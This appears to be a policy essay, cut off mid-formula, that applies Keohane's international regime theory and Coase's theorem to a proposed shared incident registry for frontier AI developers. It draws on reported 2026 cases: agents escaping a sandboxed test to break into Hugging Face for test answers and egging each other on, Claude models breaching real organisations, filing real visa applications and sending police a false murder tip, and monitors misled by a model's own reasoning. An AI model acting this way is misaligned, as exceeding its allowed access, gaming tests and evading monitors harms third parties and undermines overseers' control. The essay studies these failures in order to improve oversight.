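# International regime theory and a shared incident registry for frontier AI developers

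## International regimes and a registry of AI incidents

International regime theory is the part of political science that studies why states create and keep common rules in fields such as trade, money and nuclear materials. Its best-known version comes from the American political scientist Robert Keohane, who argued in the early 1980s that states value such rules because they make agreements easier to reach and give governments better information about one another. An incident registry for frontier AI, so far mostly hypothetical, would be a shared record where the companies that develop the most capable AI models report failures and close calls in their own systems and can read about those of their competitors.

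Like states, frontier AI developers compete, have information their rivals lack, and cannot give one another orders. Keohane's theory is an account of how actors in that position come to cooperate. It applies only partly to developers because, unlike states, they are subject to governments that can require or forbid cooperation.

### Why states build regimes

Keohane wrote against the background of Realism, which treats world politics as a contest among self-interested states with no authority above them. Realists expect conflict, so the many lasting arrangements among states looked like an anomaly. Earlier work had emphasised the theory of hegemonic stability, which holds that one dominant power supplies these arrangements and that they decay as its power does. Keohane (1982) objected in *The Demand for International Regimes* that this theory covers only the supply of arrangements and cannot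 explain why governments want them or why many outlast the distribution of power that produced them.

Political scientists call these arrangements international regimes. Stephen Krasner, introducing the 1982 collection in which Keohane's article appeared, defined a regime as the "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actor expectations converge" in one area of relations among states. States may write these down or leave them implicit. Principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, such as the belief that open trade makes countries richer. Norms are general standards of behaviour that set out rights and obligations. Rules are more specific. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the post-war trade regime, for example, members could not make discriminatory trade arrangements except under stated conditions. Decision-making procedures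 are the usual ways of making and carrying out collective choices. A regime often includes an organisation with a secretariat, but the organisation is only one part of it.

*After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984) distinguishes cooperation from harmony. In harmony, each actor's self-interested policy happens to help the others, so nobody has to adjust. Actors cooperate when they change their behavior to suit one another, which they need to do only if their interests partly conflict. Developers who would publish every failure of their own accord would be in harmony and would have no use for a registry.

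A regime is itself an agreement that takes effort to negotiate. Governments could avoid that effort by making a separate deal on each question as it comes up. To explain why they often do not, Keohane drew on the economics of market failure, where people fail to make deals that would benefit all of them, and in particular on a theorem of the economist Ronald Coase.

### The Coase theorem and its inversion

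Coase's 1960 article was about externalities, which are costs or benefits of someone's action that fall on somebody else. Keohane illustrated Coase's argument with a paint factory whose soot blows onto clothes drying in the yard of an old-fashioned laundry. The factory could stop the soot for $10,000. The laundry could enclose its yard and install indoor dryers for $20,000, which is less than the damage the soot does. Society as a whole does best if the factory cleans up, but the factory's owner, left alone, has no reason to spend anything.

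One legal remedy is to give the laundry an enforceable right to compensation, so that the factory will spend $10,000 to avoid a $20,000 judgment. Coase made the surprising claim that the soot will stop even if the law lets the factory pollute, so the legal rule only determines who pays. If the factory may pollute, the laundry can offer it a payment, *p*, of more than $10,000 and less than $20,000 to install the equipment. The factory gains *p* − $10,000 and the laundry gains $20,000 − *p*. Together they gain $10,000, so there is a price that both will accept.

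World politics looks like the case in which the law favours the polluter. Sovereignty puts the burden of an externality on the state that suffers from it, which must persuade or pay its neighbour to stop. A reader of Coase might conclude that states can bargain their way out of all such problems, and that whatever discord remains must come from interests that are truly opposed. Keohane rejected this conclusion because the theorem holds only under three conditions:

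- a legal framework that establishes liability, presumably with a government behind it;
- perfect information;
- no transaction costs, which include the costs of organising and of making side-payments.

The example shows why each condition matters. Without a court, the laundry may pay and the factory may keep polluting. Without good information, the laundry cannot tell whether the equipment costs $10,000 or $19,000, or even whether the soot comes from this factory. And if lawyers and meetings cost more than the $10,000 the bargain would create, the two owners will not bargain.

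None of the three conditions holds among states, so Keohane inverted the theorem to explain why regimes are useful. If all three held, governments could make every useful agreement separately and at no cost, and regimes would be worthless. A regime can help with each missing condition. It can establish patterns of legal liability, provide information that members hold more or less equally, and arrange the costs of bargaining so that particular agreements become easier to make.

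Keohane considered information the most important of these three functions. He expected regimes to do little to establish liability, because sovereign states can overturn any legal arrangement they set up. Regimes make bargaining easier by providing a standing forum, a secretariat, and rules that governments need not renegotiate each time. A regime makes sense only if it saves more resources than it takes to establish, and if its essential members have enough common interest to make mutually beneficial agreements possible.

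Keohane qualifies his theory in two ways that matter for a registry with half a dozen members. Later critics of Coase showed that bargaining among more than two parties may never settle, because at least one member of any coalition could do better in another. Without transaction costs, the parties can keep regrouping forever. Keohane concluded that these costs can be too low as well as too high. He also warned that the theory does not predict that useful institutions will appear. It explains regimes by the effects their founders expected, and a group may fail to create an institution that would benefit all its members. So even if developers would gain from a registry, that is only a weak reason to expect one.

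### A theory borrowed from the economics of firms

Most of the ideas in regime theory began as accounts of how businesses behave. Keohane illustrates Coase's argument about bargaining with a factory and a laundry. His account of unequal information draws on George Akerlof's study of the used-car market, where good cars go unsold because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. He also introduces the information problems that make governments wary of agreements as problems that firms face in markets with few sellers. One party may know more than the other. An agreement may itself encourage carelessness, as insurance sometimes does. A partner may make promises that it does not intend to keep or will be unable to keep.

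The closest model for a regime came from William Fellner's 1949 book on oligopoly, a market dominated by a few large firms. Each firm has to guess what the others will do. Fellner described how the firms form "quasi-agreements" about matters such as prices and quantities. No court will enforce these understandings, but they make each firm's expectations of the others more stable. Keohane thought regimes resembled quasi-agreements, and ordinary long-term contracts, far more than they resembled governments. Members constantly bend and renegotiate a regime's rules, but the rules remain useful because they tell each member roughly what to expect.

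Keohane took a model of how cooperation lasts from Oliver Williamson, another economist of the firm. Williamson assumed that firms in an oligopoly cooperate more when they communicate more and when cooperation has served them well before, and that cooperation in turn increases communication. Because of this feedback, the model has two stable states, one with high communication and cooperation and one with low. Moving from the low state to the high one requires much better outside conditions than staying in the high one does. Keohane used the model to explain why regimes survive after the power that sponsored them declines. For AI developers, it also implies that conditions good enough to sustain a working incident registry may not be good enough to start one.

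Applying Keohane's theory to frontier developers therefore returns it to the study of oligopoly, where most of it came from. Fellner and Williamson were writing about a few large companies that watch each other closely, so the argument no longer depends on treating a government as if it were a firm. But much of the cooperation in this literature is the kind that raises prices, and governments forbid it for that reason. Williamson called his low point the "competitive solution" and his high point the "collusive" one. Keohane acknowledged that a regime can serve its members at the expense of outsiders, and gave cartels as an example. Developers who set up a registry would be asking to communicate like an oligopoly about safety while continuing to compete on everything else.

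### What a registry would contain

A member is a developer that agrees to report to the registry and may read from it. The operator is the body that receives, checks, stores and passes on the reports. It corresponds to the secretariat of an international organisation.

Three US agencies have supplied a usable description of what members might report. In October 2026 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued voluntary guidance on incidents that occur while developers train and test advanced AI agents. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction, takes significant actions that compromise the limits or human oversight put in place by the organisation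 running it. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer, but not if an attacker was the primary cause, for example by planting hidden instructions in text that the agent reads.

Hoefer's example comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and nobody had hacked anything. Other developers could still learn from the case that an agent whose test environment breaks may look for the real system.

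The agencies also define a near miss as an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues for collecting near misses because they can show what repeatedly comes close to failing, whereas an accident shows what failed once. The best reason for pooling them is probably that a single developer may see too few to notice the pattern.

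Other members would learn little from a bare notice of an incident. The agencies ask developers to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agent did, keep logs that nobody can alter without detection, look for root causes and write a report afterwards. A registry would get the results of that work to other companies that could use them.

In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, distinguishes three activities that people in the field often conflate. It uses "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, which usually does not depend on an incident. Incident reporting is formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because the law requires it. Incident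 response is the work, done mostly by the affected company's own staff, of containing an ongoing incident and recovering from it.

A developer registry combines features of incident reporting and information sharing. A defined event triggers a report, as in incident reporting, but companies send their reports to one another, as in information sharing. The Forum's advice suggests that a registry should stay closer to information sharing. The Forum considers voluntary channels generally better than formal reporting for near misses and other early warnings, and it cautions that companies will withhold information if taking part in a sharing scheme can trigger a legal duty to report.

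### How public databases differ

Public records of AI incidents already exist, but they serve a different purpose from a registry shared by developers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes the main ones. The AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) finds cases by following reputable news media. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and encourages them with a leaderboard of contributors. The OECD's definition of an incident requires that harm has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near harms. The database also hosts several classification schemes, but its editors have not applied any of them to the whole collection.

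The larger limitation for learning across companies is who writes the entries. Journalists and members of the public can record only what has come to light, and they rarely have the logs that would show why it happened. A developer has the logs and may know of the event months before anyone else, or be the only one who ever knows. Near misses are the hardest for outsiders to record because, by definition, they leave little to notice. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI, although mature high-risk industries track them routinely.

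### Whether such a registry exists

As of early December 2026, none of the main schemes in force requires the leading frontier developers to report incidents to one another. The closest is a voluntary agreement that the Frontier Model Forum's member firms signed in March 2025. Six companies have taken part in the pilot: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They may share information about vulnerabilities in models, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous capabilities, including autonomy. Recipients may use this information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security. The Forum reports that the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief gives no figures or cases by which to judge them. The agreement shows that rivals will exchange some safety information, but its categories cover weaknesses,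 threats and capabilities, and an account of what a company's own agent did wrong, and why, fits them only loosely.

Existing laws require AI developers to report incidents to governments. The European Union's AI Act requires notice of serious incidents within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York has adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, but California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities. However, GovAI, a think tank, notes in *Improving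 Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* that the EU rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry, and it wants policymakers to ensure that developers do so.

The newer American schemes also centre on the federal government. The October guidance sets up channels to the three agencies that wrote it, and the White House has put a defence official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a process for developers to alert federal officials to breaches and other incidents. In September six companies signed a self-regulatory accord with the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as centred on independent audits and internal controls. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, the companies agreed to form internal safety-monitoring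 teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. None of these commitments concerns reports from one company to another. SpaceX and Nvidia signed the accord but are not in the Forum's pilot, while Amazon and Microsoft are in the pilot but did not sign.

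A planned body may come closer. In September 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies wanted to found a standards organisation without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan's (2026) *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* says it is modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* adds that the body would set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, and that its membership is undecided. Common rules would make reports comparable, which a registry needs, but would not by themselves oblige developers to share those reports with competitors.

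### Coase's conditions for states and for developers

The soot example applies to incidents with little change. Suppose one developer has learned a lesson from a failure that would save a rival $20,000 and would cost $10,000 to write up. On Coase's reasoning, the rival should buy the lesson, but it cannot because it does not know the lesson exists. Even if developers knew of each other's lessons, each of the fifteen pairs among six developers would have to agree on its own terms for price, confidentiality and use. The Frontier Model Forum had to build legal and technical mechanisms before its members could exchange anything.

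Developers differ from states most in their legal position. Courts will enforce contracts between developers, and people they harm can sue them. States build regimes partly to make up for the lack of such a legal framework, whereas a registry for developers would have to work within an existing one. Hoefer observes that a candid report, which sets out what failed and what engineers knew at the time, could be as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident.

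| Coase's condition | States | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| A legal framework that establishes liability | Largely absent: no government stands above them, and a sovereign can overturn legal patterns | Present: courts, enforceable contracts and liability law, which also make candour risky |
| Perfect information | Absent: governments know unequal amounts and may conceal their intentions | Absent: each company knows its own incidents and few of its rivals' |
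| No transaction costs | Absent: negotiation, organisation and side-payments are expensive | Absent: rivals must agree on definitions, confidentiality and permitted uses |

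## What developers do not know about one another's incidents

A registry could help more with missing information than with either of Coase's other two conditions. In July 2026 Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in one case as early as April. It looked only after OpenAI disclosed an incident of its own.

### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The agents got out, and from 10 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to find answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help. When it announced the attack on 16 July, it still did not know which model was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison recounts. An OpenAI alarm went off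 on 19 July. Staff connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July OpenAI told both Hugging Face and the public.

Anthropic began its own search on 23 July and had found three incidents by the following day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 test runs. In each incident, Anthropic had told a Claude model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access and got into a real organisation's systems. In the worst case, it reached a database holding several hundred rows of production data. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. In August, the company found a fourth incident, from January.

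The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported more unauthorised actions on 4 August. It had deliberately given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The American broadcaster KRDO reports that agents acted against real people and organisations in 10 of the institute's runs. Most of those runs involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the rest involved an OpenAI model. The institute could therefore see a pattern across two rival developers that neither could have seen in its own logs.

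Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers milder cases. Claude ran commands on other people's servers, submitted sensitive forms on live websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around the limits of a web-fetching tool. The 20 visa applications are among these cases. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one to May and the other 19 to August. Another Claude model sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

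*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not hear of it until September. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, 2026).

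| Incident (all 2026) | Occurred | Developer detected it | Those affected heard from the developer | Public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face | From 10 July | 19 July; link to Hugging Face found 20 July | 21 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Claude models breach three organisations | April at the earliest | 24 July | 27 July; one organisation still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July |
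| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaches outside systems | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Claude files 20 real visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | By early October | Early October | 9 October |
| Claude sends false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | June | By September | September | By November |

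Most of the delay came before detection. In the police case, 81 days passed between the tip and the notice, and for 72 of them Anthropic did not know about the tip. The Philadelphia police called the delay unacceptable, but even the strictest reporting deadline could have shortened it by only nine days. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face two days after its first alarm, and Anthropic contacted its victims three days after its discovery. If these cases are typical, a registry would help most by prompting members to look for incidents they have not yet detected.

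### How the news reached rivals

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that models under test had escaped a supposedly sealed environment and attacked a real company. Although preliminary, these findings were enough for Anthropic to stop all its cybersecurity tests and start reading old transcripts two days later. Little of the technical detail applied to Anthropic. OpenAI's models had defeated their isolation, whereas Anthropic's had used a connection left open by mistake, so OpenAI's fix would not have closed Anthropic's gap.

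Anthropic credits OpenAI's public blog post for prompting its review and mentions no private warning, although both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum and take part in its private sharing scheme. Anthropic then used its own post to urge other developers to search their records. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, a memo on New York's new AI law, Matias and Zhang (2026) write that developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed.

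On 26 August OpenAI revealed that in late May one of its teams had seen agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not realize how significant that activity was. Rivals therefore learned about these early signs three months after OpenAI's staff saw them. By September Anthropic had used the published material to build a test inspired by parts of the Hugging Face attack and was running it on its own models.

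An earlier warning might have prevented at least one break-in. Casar (2026), a member of the US House of Representatives, wrote in a letter to Anthropic that one of the three incidents announced in July happened in June. If OpenAI had reported its observations to a registry in late May, and Anthropic had reacted as it did in July, Anthropic would have found its April incident about two months sooner and could have closed the open connection before the June incident. A report of Anthropic's January incident could likewise have reached OpenAI six months before the Hugging Face incident. But neither company could have filed these reports at the time, because OpenAI had not understood what its team had seen and Anthropic had detected nothing.

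Early reports can also be wrong. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, with the test set-up more at fault than the model's own tendencies. By September it had concluded instead that the models had reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that their targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. A rival that acted on the July report would have checked its network settings but not changed its training.

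### Used cars, insurance and promises

Keohane argued that governments deciding whether to make an agreement need to know more than their partners' resources and official positions. They also need to know how a partner sees the situation, what it intends, and whether it would keep the agreement if circumstances turned against it. He identified three obstacles.

Information is asymmetric when one party knows more than another about what they are exchanging and both know it. Akerlof's 1970 article on used cars shows how this can stop trade altogether. Suppose that owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, with every value equally common, and that a buyer would value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. Every car ought to change hands, but only the owners know which cars are good.

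At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that want to sell. The average car on offer is worth $5,000 to its owner and so $7,500 to a buyer, who will not pay $10,000. If the price falls to $7,500, owners who value their cars at more than that withdraw. The average car is now worth $3,750 to its owner and $5,625 to a buyer, which is still less than the price. At any price *p* up to $20,000, the average car on offer is worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, which is less than *p*. So nobody trades, although every trade would have benefited both sides.

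A developer that reads a rival's incident report cannot see the logs behind it, so it cannot tell a thorough investigation from a cursory one. If members value every report as if it were average, a developer that writes excellent reports gets less back than it contributes and may start to write less detailed ones. The number of reports is also hard to interpret, because a member that files none may have well-behaved agents or poor monitoring.

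Anthropic's July review shows that a developer can be wrong about its own incidents. The review searched 141,006 runs but missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Anthropic later explained that it had relied on an AI agent to do the search quickly. A rival might have concluded from the size of the search that Anthropic had a complete account of its incidents. Unlike Akerlof's sellers, who know what they are selling, Anthropic was mistaken about its own record, so honesty alone would not have corrected the error.

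Keohane's next problem is moral hazard, the carelessness that an agreement can encourage, as insurance does. A registry could cause it if members relied on one another's warnings and spent less on their own monitoring, or if they treated filing a report as the end of the matter. In July the opposite happened, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look harder. But that was a reaction to a shock, and moral hazard would be more likely once warnings became routine.

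One incident already shows how companies that share a responsibility can both fail to meet it. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests in which Claude reached real systems. Because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding, both companies believed that the test machines had no internet access. Anthropic says that either company could have caught the problem by validating the connections beforehand or by reading the logs more thoroughly. Members of a registry could just as easily assume that someone else was watching for a particular failure.

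The last of the three is irresponsibility, Keohane's term for making commitments one may be unable to keep. A government may sign an agreement in good faith when times are good and default when they are not. Lenders face the same risk and respond by checking borrowers' credit. Keohane also worried about self-selection, because the governments keenest to join an agreement may be those that expect to take out more than they put in, just as people in poor health are keener to buy life insurance.

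A developer can break a promise to report incidents without intending to deceive anyone. If OpenAI had promised in the spring to report every control incident within a week, it would have broken that promise in June, because the people who had seen the early signs were not the ones who understood them. OpenAI has since made clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can halt a run. For the most serious alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A registry could ask for arrangements of this kind before admitting a member, to check that the member is able to keep its promise to report.

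### What counts as an incident

Members cannot compare reports unless they agree on what to report. Matias and Zhang say no standards exist for AI incidents, and doubt that transparency will be reliable without standards for both the initial report and the later analysis. The closest thing to a common definition is in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the voluntary American guidance from October. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for the most advanced AI.

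Under the agencies' definition, an agent in a control incident may compromise either explicit or implicit limits. A definition limited to explicit rules might have missed the police tip. Anthropic had told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms.

The definition also requires that neither the developer nor an adversary instructed the agent, which is harder to apply to the break-ins at Anthropic. The company had told Claude to attack a computer system and had not said which systems were off limits. It could have argued that it had instructed the attacks and that only the target was wrong. A better reading is that Anthropic had implicitly limited the task to a simulation, and that attacking a real company went beyond it. But two developers could reasonably classify the same event differently,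 so a registry would need to publish its decisions on such cases for members to follow.

There is good reason to exclude actions that an adversary directed, including those caused by a flaw someone hid in the model beforehand, because they need a different remedy. Attacks call for better defences against attackers, while incidents with no attacker require developers to look at training and containment. Mixing the two in one registry would make both patterns harder to see. However, a developer can't classify an event until it knows the cause, which may take weeks, so the first version of a report should allow "cause unknown".

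The agencies observe that an AI system is the source of a control incident, while a computer system or its data is the target of a cybersecurity incident. By that test, the Hugging Face break-in was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI, and a registry would hold two unconnected records of it unless somebody linked them. The AI agents in this case also instructed one another. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to act against a real company and went ahead when another agent gave it permission. The action presumably still counts as uninstructed, since the second agent was neither OpenAI nor an adversary.

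The agencies' definition of a near miss leaves even more to judgement, because it depends on whether a risk was reasonably foreseeable or imminent. The main headings of their guidance also don't mention competitors. The guidance sets out ten practices, and the last three are to coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly. A developer could do all three without telling its competitors directly, so they might learn of an incident only from the news.

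### The visa case as a record

Members need common definitions to know when to report, and common fields so that readers can compare reports. A registry entry for the visa case might look like this, based on the facts that Hoefer, EconoTimes and Anthropic have published.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Type | Control incident; no sign that an adversary directed the agent |
| Dates | One filing in May and 19 in August; detected by early October |
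| System | A Claude model under test, with live web access |
| Task | Fill in a practice copy of a US government form |
| Trigger | The practice copy failed to load |
| Action | The model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it |
| Number of occurrences | 20 |
| Those affected | US State Department |
| Actual harm | Minimal: the department processed none of the applications and reported no compromise of its systems |
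| Potential harm | To be assessed: false records in a government process |
| How detected | Anthropic's staff reviewed transcripts |
| Cause | Suspected: a broken test page combined with access to the live web |
| Correction | Some live web functions switched off, access narrowed, more oversight |
| What others should check | Test runs in which a practice page failed and the agent went on working |

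A rival would probably find the trigger and the last line most useful. Most developers do not test their agents on visa forms, but many will have run tests in which some page or tool failed to load, and they could search their transcripts for such cases the same day. The detection field shows members which kind of search works. It also guards against moral hazard, since a member whose entries always read "notified by the victim" is evidently not doing much monitoring.

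Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Counting the applications separately would make Anthropic look 20 times worse than a developer whose agent had filed one. Recording a single incident without a count would conceal that the failure went on for months. One record with a count avoids both problems, provided that the cause was the same each time.

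NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to set up severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but leave their design to future work. Scoring the harm done, the obvious approach, works badly for the visa case, which caused almost none. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found a more general form of this problem by applying eight reporting criteria to ten incidents and checking at each step whether they would have raised an alarm. Under the criteria, five incidents called for escalation and two for an alert, while three were dismissed.

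One of the two alerts concerned a platform for AI agents that had left its database exposed. The actual harm scored 2 or 3 on a five-point scale, but it could have reached 4 or 5 if someone had exploited the weakness. The incident met only the criterion for near misses. Gomez and colleagues also found that existing law mostly covers incidents only after they cause harm. Under California's SB 53, even the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. To help developers learn from incidents, a registry would do better to ask for two scores, one for the harm that occurred and one for the harm that could plausibly have occurred. The second score is a matter of opinion, so the incident report should explain the reasoning behind it.

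Under some of the same study's criteria, several minor incidents may deserve attention together if they share a cause. Gomez and colleagues point out that a developer can apply such a test only to its own incidents, and that spotting a pattern across companies requires data from all of them. They think suitably anonymised sharing could supply that data. European financial regulation already requires banks to add up computer failures that have the same root cause, but each bank counts only its own.

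A developer that sees only its own data can easily miss a rare failure. Anthropic initially found three incidents in 141,006 runs. A developer with the same underlying rate but a tenth as many runs would expect 0.3 incidents. If incidents occur independently, its chance of seeing none is e<sup>−0.3</sup>, or about 74%. Six such developers would together expect 1.8 incidents, and the chance that all six would see none falls to about 17%. These figures are rough, because the real rates surely differ between companies and Anthropic's initial count turned out to be too low.

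### An operator that checks reports

Akerlof noted that markets deal with uncertain quality through guarantees, brand names and licences. For a registry, the equivalent would be an operator that examined each report before passing it on. The operator would return reports with missing fields, ask follow-up questions, link related cases and tell members when a report changed. Members would no longer have to judge each other's candour from the text alone.

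The operator might ask questions like those in Casar's letter. He asked what period and which models the 141,006 runs covered, whether Anthropic could confirm that the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and whose job it was to read the logs. He had asked most of these questions in August and thought the answers insufficient. Casar was writing as a member of Congress who wanted to hold the company to account, but a rival's safety team would want to know the same things. An operator could make answering such questions a condition of membership.

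The registry would need to be especially careful about causes, because the reasoning that AI agents write out as they work may not explain what they did. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims in July about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote. To test the explanation, its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 model from several points mid-incident and altered the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the target was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Matias and Zhang argue that some training methods also give models an incentive to mislead investigators, a problem for which science has no reliable remedy. The cause field should therefore record whether the developer only read the transcript or also ran an experiment.

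If a member's report is complete and consistent but false, the operator cannot discover this by checking the fields, so somebody would have to look at the logs.

### Outsiders inside the companies

Keohane thought a government's ability to keep secrets could be a handicap in negotiations, because outsiders who cannot see how it reaches its decisions find it harder to judge whether it will keep its word. A closed government may be as sincere as an open one but has more trouble proving it.

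Frontier developers do not let outsiders investigate their incidents by default, but two have done so since the summer. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and published its findings on the same day as OpenAI. METR then signed an agreement with Anthropic to examine the Claude break-ins. Anthropic says it gave METR wide access to transcripts and allowed employees to share confidential information, initially for eight weeks.

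Both companies have since made longer-term arrangements. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions and has done so. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations that would work inside the company. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

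The best evidence for Keohane's claim is that Anthropic found its January incident before METR had started work, while putting together transcripts for METR to read. The prospect of an outside reader made the company's account more complete, which a partner relying on that account would want. The July explanation also changed after closer study, although that change came from Anthropic's own experiments.

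The comparison with governments is also weaker because assessors need a developer's permission, whereas an open government cannot easily stop being open when the press and the legislature do not depend on its permission. The first METR agreement could continue only if both sides consented, and access for one outsider does not guarantee access for another. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic announced the agreement a day after the Financial Times revealed that the company had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1, then its latest model, from the UK AI Security Institute. A rival judging Anthropic's credibility would want to know how long the present access will last and whether Anthropic could end it after an embarrassing report.

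A company can be open with an assessor without being open with its competitors. METR now works inside both companies, so it may be better placed than any other private body to notice the same failure in both. Unless its contracts let it tell each company what it learned at the other, they will still have to wait for publication. A registry operator would need the assessors' access and permission to pass on what it learns.

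### Incidents that nobody detects

A registry cannot contain an incident that no member has noticed, and the record of 2026 suggests there are many. Victims may not raise the alarm, since two of the organisations that Claude broke into did not know it had happened. Automated monitoring also misses incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. This is a reason for developers to give outsiders an easy way to contact them, as the October guidance recommends.

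OpenAI and Anthropic learned different things about their monitors. OpenAI had software that reads an agent's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI says that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got in. A registry could easily pass on the lesson that monitors should also run on internal tests. Anthropic's finding is more troubling. When it tried new monitors on its old incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5. The model had concluded that nothing real was at stake, and its reasoning led the monitors to the same conclusion. If several developers use similar monitors, all of them may miss the same kind of incident, and the registry would then have no record of a weakness they share.

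Developers would miss some patterns even if they all shared everything. Gomez and colleagues give the example of influence campaigns, linked to Russian military intelligence, that used AI to produce fake news articles in bulk. Intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors identified these campaigns from evidence outside the AI companies' systems. Unless a registry also accepted reports from such people, it would cover only agent activity that developers' logs can capture.

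A member's silence is therefore hard to interpret. In September Anthropic reported a far larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. Nineteen days later the company discovered the false police tip, which had been in its records since July. The two findings are compatible, because the tip was much less serious than a break-in and the search had looked for signs of internet access in particular kinds of transcript. But a competitor that had read only the September result could easily have concluded that nothing else had happened. A member that reports no incidents should have to say how many runs it searched, how it searched them and what it was looking for.

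## The cost of setting up a registry and who bears it

Developers who want to learn from one another's incidents must first agree on terms, which takes lawyers, engineers and months of meetings. Keohane expected regimes to develop only where negotiating each agreement separately would take more effort than founding a regime and negotiating the same agreements within it.

### When a registry pays for itself

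For a registry, Keohane's condition is

*N*·*a* > *F* + *N*·*r*

where

- *N* is the number of kinds of information that the registry is to cover, such as jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), break-ins by agents, or near misses;
- *a* is the cost of arranging the exchange of one kind through separate agreements;
- *F* is the one-off cost of founding the registry;
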